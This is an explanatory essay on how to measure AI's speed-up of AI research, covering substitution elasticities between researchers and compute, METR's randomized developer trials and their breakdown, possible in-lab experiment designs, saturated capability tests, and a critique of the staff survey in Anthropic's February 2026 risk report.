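In a Cobb-Douglas model, enough labor can always make up for a shortage of compute. With the same compute, a thousandfold labor uplift would speed up algorithmic progress 45-fold and a millionfold uplift 2,000-fold, which is hard to believe for a science that depends on experiments. Greenblatt trusts the formula for increases of up to about 30-fold and thinks it could be quite wrong beyond that.

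The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. A company that watches its costs will then use *σ*% more compute per researcher. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and at 0 they work only in a fixed ratio, like cars and steering wheels. Cobb-Douglas is the special case where *σ* is exactly 1. The general formula, known as CES for "constant elasticity of substitution", is

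$$R = \left[\alpha L^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

When *σ* is below 1, *ρ* is negative, and a fixed stock of computers puts a ceiling on how fast research can go. As labor grows without limit, the labor term approaches zero and research effort approaches a maximum of $(1-\alpha)^{1/\rho}$ times its original level. The table shows the ceiling when labor and compute have equal weight, and the uplift needed to reach a multiplier of 2 or 3.

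| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible multiplier | Uplift for a multiplier of 2 | Uplift for a multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | None | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | None | 4 | 9 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 22 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 5.8 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Out of reach | Out of reach |

For a multiplier of 2, the requirement changes little until the elasticity gets close to 0.5. For a multiplier of 3, which the example needs to double overall progress, the requirement rises from about 6 to 42 over the same range. The disagreement about compute bottlenecks therefore matters far more for a threshold like Anthropic's than for one set at a doubling of algorithmic progress.

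Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from data on AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-year observations. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that decade. If the two are substitutes, companies should have used a lot more compute per researcher as a result, and they did. The estimated elasticity was 2.58.

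Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, which assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have grown so much that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though chips have become cheaper. In this second model, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments. The same dataset can therefore support the view that compute is hardly a bottleneck or the view that it is the only one, depending on the model used.

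The data can't settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data, and the second model is meant to estimate the effect of changes in that number. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

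The first estimate has problems too. Companies were spending heavily on compute during those years for reasons that had little to do with wages, and some of that spending shows up in the model as substitution. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently as a check, the elasticity dropped to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but the first estimate was above 1, and an elasticity below 1 implies a ceiling.

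Both of them later co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that calls the findings inconclusive. It proposes that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and experiment compute and compare the results. This would be expensive, so the paper also suggests a cheaper substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

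People lack good data from AI research, so they have used estimates from other industries. Economists have estimated an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing. If that applied to AI research, progress on fixed hardware could never be more than about 6 times as fast, however good the AI. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI research is less constrained than this. The manufacturing data come from small changes in the mix of labor and capital, often only about twofold, and cover cases where companies had more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Given time, companies also reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, and estimates over longer periods are higher. As algorithms become more efficient, the same computers can also run more experiments at a given level of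 capability.

One reply is that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is a strong argument against an elasticity near zero, but a weaker one against a moderate value such as 0.7, because far more people were working on the problem by the end of that period, which could have partly made up for the lost experiments.

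Davidson concludes that *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which means an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. In that range, the example needs an uplift of 9 to 12, so the Cobb-Douglas shortcut is good enough for deciding when overall progress would double, but it would be a poor guide to how far progress could accelerate after that. Davidson's range is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited labor, and he considers a harder bottleneck a serious possibility.

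Modelers often assume the relative importance of research labor and experiment compute instead of estimating it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), let experiment compute alone drive algorithmic progress, partly because this keeps the model simple. Uplift would then have no effect on that progress. Tadepalli leaves out experiment compute, while naming it as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Neither model can show how the two inputs trade off, and a forecast from either one reflects the choice of which input to include.

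Training compute may also be a bottleneck. The chain of formulas treats better algorithms and more training compute as separate factors that multiply, but some algorithms help only in very large models. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that accounts for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed only 2.6. If future algorithms are like this, a laboratory whose AI finds 27-fold better algorithms in a year may have to wait for more training compute to get the full benefit. The required uplift would then be higher than any figure in the tables.

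### Bottlenecks among research tasks

Everything above starts from a researcher's uplift, but AI speeds up particular tasks, and the slow tasks limit overall progress. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a large set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and examines what happens when the machines improve. A parameter *θ* sets how much weak tasks reduce total output. At *θ* = 1, research output is the ordinary average of output on all the tasks, so high output on one task can make up for low output on another. At *θ* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the weakest values. That value of *θ* corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5.

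If machines account for a third of research spending (roughly their share of research and development spending in general) and *θ* is −1, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25 even if every existing machine became infinitely good at what it already does. If AI can do only half of the machines' work, and things like microscopes and buildings do the rest, the factor is 1.44.

Much larger gains come from handing human tasks to AI. Let *s* be the machines' share of spending and *h* the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. With infinitely productive machines and *θ* = −1, the speedup is

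$$\frac{1}{\left[h(1-s)\right]^{2}}$$

With *s* at one third, AI that automates a quarter of the human tasks can speed up progress by a factor of at most 4. The limit rises to 9 if it automates half the tasks and 225 if it automates 90%. Jones concludes that how many tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to make machines about 100 times as productive if it automated 60% of the human tasks, but only about 10 times as productive if it automated 80%.

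Setting *s* to zero applies the same formula to researchers' own work. To give researchers the uplift of about 7 that the example calls for, AI would have to take over at least 63% of their work, even if it did its part instantly and for free. An uplift of 3.5 would require at least 47%. A real AI that needs time, money and supervision would have to cover more. In this model, the share of work that AI does limits the uplift but doesn't determine it, so two laboratories with the same labor share can move at very different speeds.

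Jones's case for a *θ* of about −1 in AI research rests mainly on an earlier study with Ahmadpoor of how team members combine to produce papers and patents. It found *θ* below zero in every one of hundreds of fields, with a median near −1. Jones adds an example from economics, where computers made statistical calculations millions of times faster but economists' understanding improved far less. Both are good evidence that bottlenecks are common. But the study varied the people on a team, not the abilities of a machine, and AI research has an advantage over most fields because nearly all of its work happens on computers. Kwa uses the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce to estimate that the elasticity between coding and other research work is 0.5 or higher, which would make Jones's median the most pessimistic value that still fits.

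## Experiments that compare work with and without AI

The economic models take researcher uplift as given, so someone has to measure it. As with the progress multiplier, half of the comparison is missing, because we can't observe how much a researcher who used AI would have done in the same time without it. Comparing heavy users of AI with light users doesn't help much, because heavy users may be faster programmers to begin with, or may have the kind of work that AI does well.

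An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning which people use AI, or which tasks they use it on. On average, the two groups then have the same mix of talent and difficulty, including differences that nobody recorded, so the group without AI shows how the other group would have done without it. Chance still leaves the groups a little uneven, but that error shrinks as the experiment grows, whereas adding participants doesn't reduce the error from comparing enthusiasts with skeptics.

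### METR's trial of early 2025

Early experiments found large gains on artificial tasks. In one, developers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot wrote a very basic web server 56% faster. In another, Google had 96 of its engineers build the same logging service, and those given three AI features finished about 21% faster than those without, according to DX's *How much does AI impact development speed?*, a newsletter summary of the trial.

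Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested AI on real work instead. For METR, they recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the tasks were listed beforehand, developers couldn't appear more productive by splitting one task into several. The developers earned $150 an hour and completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

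The trial measured the change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Adjusted for task difficulty, *S* was +19%, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from +2% to +39%. With AI, the developers worked at 1/1.19, or 84%, of their normal pace.

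Before the tasks, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, although AI had slowed them down. A 20% cut would have meant working at 1.25 times their normal pace, about 1.5 times the speed that Becker and colleagues measured. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

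Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Their projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and they knew them very well, so the AI often lacked context that the developers had in their heads.

The trial had only 16 developers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown begins at 2%, so the true slowdown could have been trivial. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed is more secure, because even with a 2% slowdown they would not have saved the 20% of their time they thought they had. But the trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI does for programmers. It tested models from early 2025 on people who were not AI researchers, and Becker and colleagues warned that better models might speed up the same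 developers.

### Why the design broke down

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), a speedup of about 1.22x. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), a speedup of about 1.04x. Both intervals include no change.

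METR doesn't trust these figures, because by then many developers refused to work without AI. Some declined to join a study that would make them do half of their tasks without it. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. If that estimate was right, the experiment left out tasks that AI speeds up tenfold.

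For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 1 hour each and the other five to 9 hours each. All ten then take 50 hours instead of 100, a speedup of 2. If the developer submits only the second five, the experiment will find a speedup of 1.11. The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the submitted tasks, but it can't correct for the ones left out.

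| What developers did | Likely error in the measured speedup | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to take part | Too low | The people who expect the most from AI are missing |
| Held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand | Too low | The tasks on which AI saves the most time are missing |
| Abandoned tasks after the coin ruled out AI | Probably too low | If they drop the longest tasks, work without AI looks quicker than it is |
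| Did other work while an agent ran | Unclear | Counting the wait overstates the time taken with AI; ignoring the time spent supervising understates it |
| Finished to a different standard with AI | Unclear | Extra tests and documentation take time, while sloppier code saves it |

Abandoned tasks are in principle the worst of these problems, because they undo the random assignment. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR also made the first two problems worse by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50, although it thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more.

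METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds. Including the withheld tasks could raise the estimated speedup only so far, because AI can't save more time on a task than it would take by hand. Suppose the withheld tasks make up a fifth of the hours a developer would need to do everything by hand, and the remaining tasks take 4% less time with AI, as they did for the new recruits. Even if AI did the withheld tasks instantly, total time would fall by only 23%, a speedup of 1.3. If the withheld tasks make up half of the hours, the limit is about 2.1. There is no similar limit on the speedup of developers who didn't take part at all.

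*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyzes the same data to try to estimate the size of the bias. It found a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on other tasks. Deliberately giving more weight to the tasks and developers with the largest gains raised the overall estimate to about 20%. This is a useful check, but it can only reweight tasks that developers submitted, so it leaves out the 20-hour jobs they withheld.

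By the end of that winter, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the method unreliable. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials at higher pay, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop developers from choosing tasks but would make them even less willing to join.

### Designs that could work inside a laboratory

An AI company has an advantage over METR because it decides which models its staff can use. It also doesn't have to remove AI completely, since most researchers would accept a model from a few months earlier for a few weeks, even if they would never go back to working without AI. Four designs use these advantages, though no laboratory appears to have published results from any of them. Google's logging trial is the nearest precedent, but it measured one fixed programming task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: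 The jagged frontier* (2026), the company's November account of AI's effect on its research, covers agent use, researchers' time, code and experiments, and lists no randomized comparison.

**Random withdrawal.** The company could take the newest model away from randomly chosen researchers for a week at a time, leaving them the previous one. This would estimate how much the newest model adds to the previous one, not how much AI adds in total. The company need not lose much research output. For example, the experiment could cover 250 researchers over four weeks, with a tenth of the researcher-weeks assigned to the older model. If the new model raises output by 30%, the company would lose about 2.3% of its research output for the month. If output typically varies by a factor of about 1.6 from one researcher-week to the next, the company could estimate output with the new model at between roughly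 1.2 and 1.4 times output with the older one.

The company can get that precision only if it can measure how much research people do in a week, perhaps by timing how long they take to finish tasks they listed in advance. People would also put off work that suits the new model until they got it back, which would exaggerate its value. Some would ask a colleague who still had the model to run a job for them, making the model seem less useful than it is.

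**Staggered access.** When a new model is ready, randomly chosen teams could get it a few weeks before everyone else. This estimates the same gain from one model to the next, but nobody loses a tool they already rely on, and the only disadvantage is that some teams have to wait. The first weeks may understate the model's value because teams need time to learn what it is good for, and its successor may arrive soon after. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A researcher who had run a trial of AI in biology complained in a post for METR (2026) that in-depth studies often don't fit into commercial release cycles.

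A company could repeat this at every release and multiply the results. Three models that each raised output by 30% would together raise it 2.2-fold. Errors would also compound. If the true gain were 20% or 40% each time, the total would be 1.7-fold or 2.7-fold.

**Matched projects.** The company could pair similar research projects and randomly choose one in each pair to be done entirely without AI, or with much weaker AI. This comes closest to measuring a progress multiplier, because it includes the time spent choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and discovering that an approach was hopeless. It would also delay research far more than the other experiments. If AI doubles the speed of research, every project without it takes twice as long. Research projects are so unpredictable that even well-matched pairs might typically differ in length by a factor of two by chance. With that much variation,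 the company would need about two dozen pairs to estimate a true speedup of 2 to within a range of 1.5 to 2.7. A company in a race is unlikely to slow down two dozen projects. If it let teams volunteer instead of assigning them at random, differences between AI enthusiasts and skeptics would again distort the comparison.

**Older models.** Some researchers could work for a while with a model from a year or two earlier, to measure how much uplift has grown since then. Using a model from 2024 would measure nearly all the uplift, since Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude only later systems from their imaginary company without AI. But the older the model, the more researchers will resent using it and the harder they will be to recruit, a problem METR has already had. The company must also keep the old model running, and its current tools may suit that model badly, which would inflate the apparent gain.

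Shared computers complicate the first, second and fourth designs. freeCodeCamp, a site that teaches programming, warns that tests of AI products have a similar problem, because users with priority access to the best model lengthen the queue for everyone else. Suppose 20 researchers share a cluster that can run 100 experiments a week, and better AI lets ten of them submit twice as many experiments as the other ten. If the cluster is always full, the first ten will get about 67 experiments done and the others about 33. Comparing the two groups would suggest that AI doubles output, but the laboratory still runs 100 experiments a week.

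Giving each group its own half of the cluster would fix this. Both groups would run 50 experiments, and the group with better AI would make more progress only if it ran better experiments. This also matches the definition of a progress multiplier, which holds compute fixed. Staggered access with separate compute budgets therefore looks like the most practical of these options. It would miss gains that take months to appear, but a company could use it at every release without falling behind.

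### Tests in which AI does the research itself

Testing the AI alone is easier because it doesn't need human participants, who may refuse to take part. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

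The test shows that, on one kind of work, models went in a year from slightly below a skilled person's half-day result to far above it. The 52-fold figure is neither an uplift nor a multiplier. Anthropic cautions that it depends on how inefficient the starting code is and is not a speedup of real training. It also doesn't measure time saved, because Anthropic doesn't say how long a person would need to reach 52-fold, if a person could.

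Estimating uplift from this result requires knowing how much of a researcher's time the task takes. If researchers spend 5% of their week making code run faster and AI reduces that to nothing, they get through their work about 1.05 times as fast (1/0.95). With Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55, algorithms would improve about 3% faster. This could be an underestimate, because if optimizing code took very little effort, experiments might also run faster, which is like having more computers. But that gain depends on how inefficient the laboratory's real experiments are, which the test doesn't measure.

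The choice of task also favors AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists optimization among the kinds of work where progress is easy to check and agents complete projects that would take experts days or weeks. It found agents much weaker at work that required strategic judgment.

Anthropic has also tested AI on less neatly defined work. In one project, agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one, and were scored on the share of a known performance gap they closed. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97%. The agents' score is impressive, but the experiment compared results rather than speeds. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a week, and cost about $18,000. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer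 cleanly to full-sized models.

In another test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and had models suggest a better next step. A second model, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. A model that helps researchers correct mistakes is valuable, but these results don't support letting it choose every step.

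Results from everyday work are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but that they succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of finished models. The 46% average doesn't show which failures hold up a project. Similarly, OpenAI expects progress to lag behind its measures of research activity because AI research has many potential bottlenecks (*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, September 2026).

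### When the tests saturate

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Once a model solves nearly every task, the test is saturated and the result depends on the few longest tasks.

Cotra gives an example from early 2026, when METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than five times the estimate, so the test could show that the model was good but not how good it was. A much better successor might have received nearly the same score, and anyone using the test to detect acceleration could have missed it.

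The remedy is longer tasks, but these are expensive because experts have to be found and paid for days or weeks of work on each one. METR has therefore often had to guess how long a person would take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much this uncertainty matters. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Horizons are therefore more reliable for tracking the trend than for measuring how long an AI can work alone.

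METR published a harder set of tests in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research, which the rest of the title describes as "getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

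METR's staff design evaluations as part of their job, so they were good judges, and the result is evidence that some research work still depends on people. It also illustrates why research judgment is slow and expensive to test, even with longer tasks. A computer can check whether code runs faster, but only an expert can say whether a research idea is any good.

Ramez Naam, a critic of forecasts based on time horizons, argues that even unsaturated tests are misleading. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the companies' own data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation and from differences in what counts as a task, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Still, such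 a large gap is a good reason not to convert a benchmark horizon directly into hours of researchers' work saved.

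## Surveys that ask researchers how much AI speeds them up

A survey is the easiest way to estimate uplift, because nobody has to give up their tools and a company can question its staff about a model it hasn't released. But respondents have to imagine the same month without AI, and they can get this badly wrong. In METR's trial of early 2025, developers whom AI had slowed down believed it had sped them up. People also mean different things by "faster", so honest answers about the same working week can differ by a factor of two or more.

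### Answers from 1.15 to 4

In late 2024 the AI 2027 forecasters asked four frontier AI researchers how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, compared with having only models from 2022 or earlier. The median answer was a factor of 1.15. One of the forecasters later thought this was too high, because at least two respondents' other answers suggested that they had confused faster labor with faster progress.

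Anthropic has surveyed its staff about their own productivity. In November 2025, the median heavy user of Claude Opus 4.5 reported being twice as productive. In February 2026, 16 employees estimated that Opus 4.6 made them between 30% and 700% more productive, with a median of 100%. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported in April that the geometric mean of staff estimates was "on the order of 4×" compared with no AI. (A few very large answers raise a geometric mean less than they raise an ordinary average.) METR describes this last survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. METR ran its own survey that spring, with more respondents and more careful questions.

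| Date | Respondents | What they estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 4 frontier AI researchers | Progress multiplier | Median 1.15 |
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 Anthropic staff, on Opus 4.5 | Own productivity | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 Anthropic staff, on Opus 4.6 | Own productivity | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
| April 2026 | About 130 Anthropic staff, on Mythos Preview | Own productivity | Geometric mean about 4 |
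| February to April 2026 | 349 technical workers, on any AI tools | Value of their work | Median 1.4 to 2 |
| The same | The same | Speed on their tasks | Median 3 |

The Anthropic rows are weak evidence of a trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview amounts to about 16-fold growth a year, but doubts the absolute figures and suspects that the heaviest users of AI were the most likely to respond. The growth rate is also doubtful because it compares the median of 16 people's answers with the geometric mean of 130 people's. Comparing the two earlier surveys in the same way would suggest that Opus 4.6 was no improvement on Opus 4.5, which probably reflects who answered.

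### METR's survey of technical workers

METR found its 349 respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts. More than a third were academics or PhD students, so the results describe technical workers in general better than they describe AI company staff. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusually strong views on the subject.

METR measured speed by asking respondents how long their tasks would have taken without AI. It measured value by asking how many months they would have needed without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would still have produced without AI. The median speedup was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

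METR expected the gap between speed and value, but the gaps among the value questions are a reason for caution. Someone who would have needed two months to match last month's work should also say that they would have produced half as much value in one month. Many respondents' answers didn't match in this way. Switching between questions that should give similar answers changed the median by a factor of about 1.4, nearly as much as respondents thought a year of AI improvements had.

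On that longer comparison, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. They thought the gain had grown by half in the past year and expected it to grow by a quarter in the next. METR notes that the 1.3 is consistent with what developers in its early-2025 trial believed. This is weak support for the estimate, because the trial found that AI had slowed those developers down. The agreement shows that people remember their impressions consistently, but those impressions may have been wrong.

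METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group. METR offers several explanations:

- They know about the earlier trial and correct their answers toward the truth.
- They know about it and correct too far.
- They do different work from the other respondents.
- They have less freedom to switch to the kinds of work where AI helps most.

METR leans weakly toward the first explanation. If that is right, other respondents might also give lower numbers after reading about the trial. This would be easy to test by showing the trial's results to half of them before they answer.

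The highest answers also looked doubtful when METR checked them. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. METR could look at the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions didn't fit what AI agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this increased output more than value. The other two said too little for METR to judge.

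As another check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, which seems to fit a large gain, though METR regards it as weak evidence. METR had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the salaries, nobody had to pay, and most of the benefit of a more productive employee goes to the employer. Overall, METR thinks averages this high could be correct, but that people might well give smaller numbers if they thought for longer.

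### One week, three truthful answers

Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week reading, meeting colleagues and planning experiments, none of which AI speeds up. The researcher spends another 6 hours directing agents to write necessary code that would have taken 30 hours by hand. In the last 4 hours, the researcher has an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken 60 hours by hand. The dashboard is nice to have, but about as useful as 4 hours of ordinary work.

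| Question | Comparison | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much longer would last week's tasks have taken without AI? | 120 hours against 40 | 3 |
| How much longer would equally valuable work have taken? | 64 hours against 40 | 1.6 |
| How much faster do the laboratory's algorithms improve, if AI helps everyone this much? | 1.6 to the power 0.55, Greenblatt's labor exponent | 1.3 |

All three answers are correct. The answer of 3 counts the dashboard at its full 60 hours, although nobody would have built it by hand. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys have counted this way. It gives the example of a website that would have taken 30 times as long to build without AI. A person who spends a tenth of the week on such a website can claim to work almost 4 times as fast, even if AI doesn't speed up the rest of their work.

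Counting only the work people hand to AI gives a still larger number. In the example, agents did 90 hours of work in 10, a ninefold speedup. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) applied this kind of measure to records of seven METR technical staff using Claude Code. AI made the assisted tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper bounds on uplift and expects the true values to be substantially lower.

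The drop from 1.6 to 1.3 reflects the fixed supply of experiment compute. Individual researchers can easily overlook this limit because they mostly notice their own pace. The 2024 survey asked directly for the progress multiplier, but some respondents still seem to have reported uplift instead.

Respondents may also differ in what they compare their current speed with. Greenblatt guesses that Opus 4.5 gave Anthropic's staff an uplift of 1.3 and Mythos Preview 1.55. If so, an employee who compared Mythos Preview with no AI should say 1.55, but one who compared it with Opus 4.5 should say only 1.2. Anthropic avoided this ambiguity in its April survey by specifying a comparison with no AI, but people who have worked with AI for years then have to remember or guess how fast they would work without it.

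Researchers can also misjudge how much a new model helps when they have only just started using it. A reader of Greenblatt's Redwood Research post observed that people who have just received a better model tend to think of the old chores it now finishes quickly, and have yet to notice which tasks have become the new bottleneck. Similarly, Anthropic reported that in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, there were several claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed or of a different kind. Some apparent discoveries turned out to be competent execution of a person's idea.

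### The survey in Anthropic's February risk report

Surveys have also served as safety evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's automated tests had saturated, so the argument rested mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The crucial question, which was about labor rather than speed, was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met this threshold.

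METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey could not support the conclusion. The most serious problem was that the lowest probability employees could select was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who thought the chance was 45% gave the same answer as one who thought it was zero. That makes the survey almost useless for establishing that a risk is very low. METR also doubted that employees could judge how much better a model might perform with improved tools, particularly if they had barely used the model.

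The framing may have encouraged reassuring answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the dangerous capability level, and the key question appeared under a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR classed both the framing and the small sample as minor issues, but a sample of 16 is small enough to matter. If a tenth of the relevant staff thought the model had reached that level, a random group of 16 would include none of them about one time in five.

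Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations, and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But checking only the worrying answers can bias the results even if everybody is honest, because some of the other 11 may also have misread the question and nobody asked them to clarify.

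One of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR's original review listed this as a significant issue with the presentation of the evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one didn't say.

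METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely for reasons from outside the report. These included its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR also thought Anthropic's question left out an important danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analyzed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously without the model replacing a whole researcher.

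METR expected Anthropic to respond to the review by acknowledging the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to the report's description of the software improvements. METR therefore dropped both criticisms from an updated version of its review, but kept its objections to the answer options, the framing and the sample.

Anthropic's next survey of this kind, on Mythos Preview, had 18 participants, hardly more than the previous one. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would again lower these numbers, but this time it published the answers without holding one. This avoided the one-sided checking but left any misunderstandings uncorrected.

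Anthropic published a fuller version of the Mythos results with its next model, Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz was struck by the gap between what employees thought Mythos could already do and what they thought it would likely do within three months. Employees were almost evenly divided on whether Mythos would handle ambiguous week-long tasks within three months. Answers like these are largely forecasts about future tools, the kind of judgment METR trusted least.

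### What a true fourfold uplift would imply

Greenblatt objects to the April figure of 4 because of what it would imply if taken strictly, as if employees did everything four times as fast. For a researcher with a fixed mix of tasks, AI would have to eliminate at least three quarters of the working week, counting time spent in meetings and deciding what to do next.

Greenblatt estimates in a Redwood Research post that such an uplift would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to Anthropic's threshold of 2. It would also shorten Greenblatt's median forecasts, from four years to about 1.3 for an AI that automates coding, and from five years to about 2.5 for one that equals human AI researchers. The forecasts would shorten mostly because an uplift that large would show that AI was already very capable, and less because of the extra speed.

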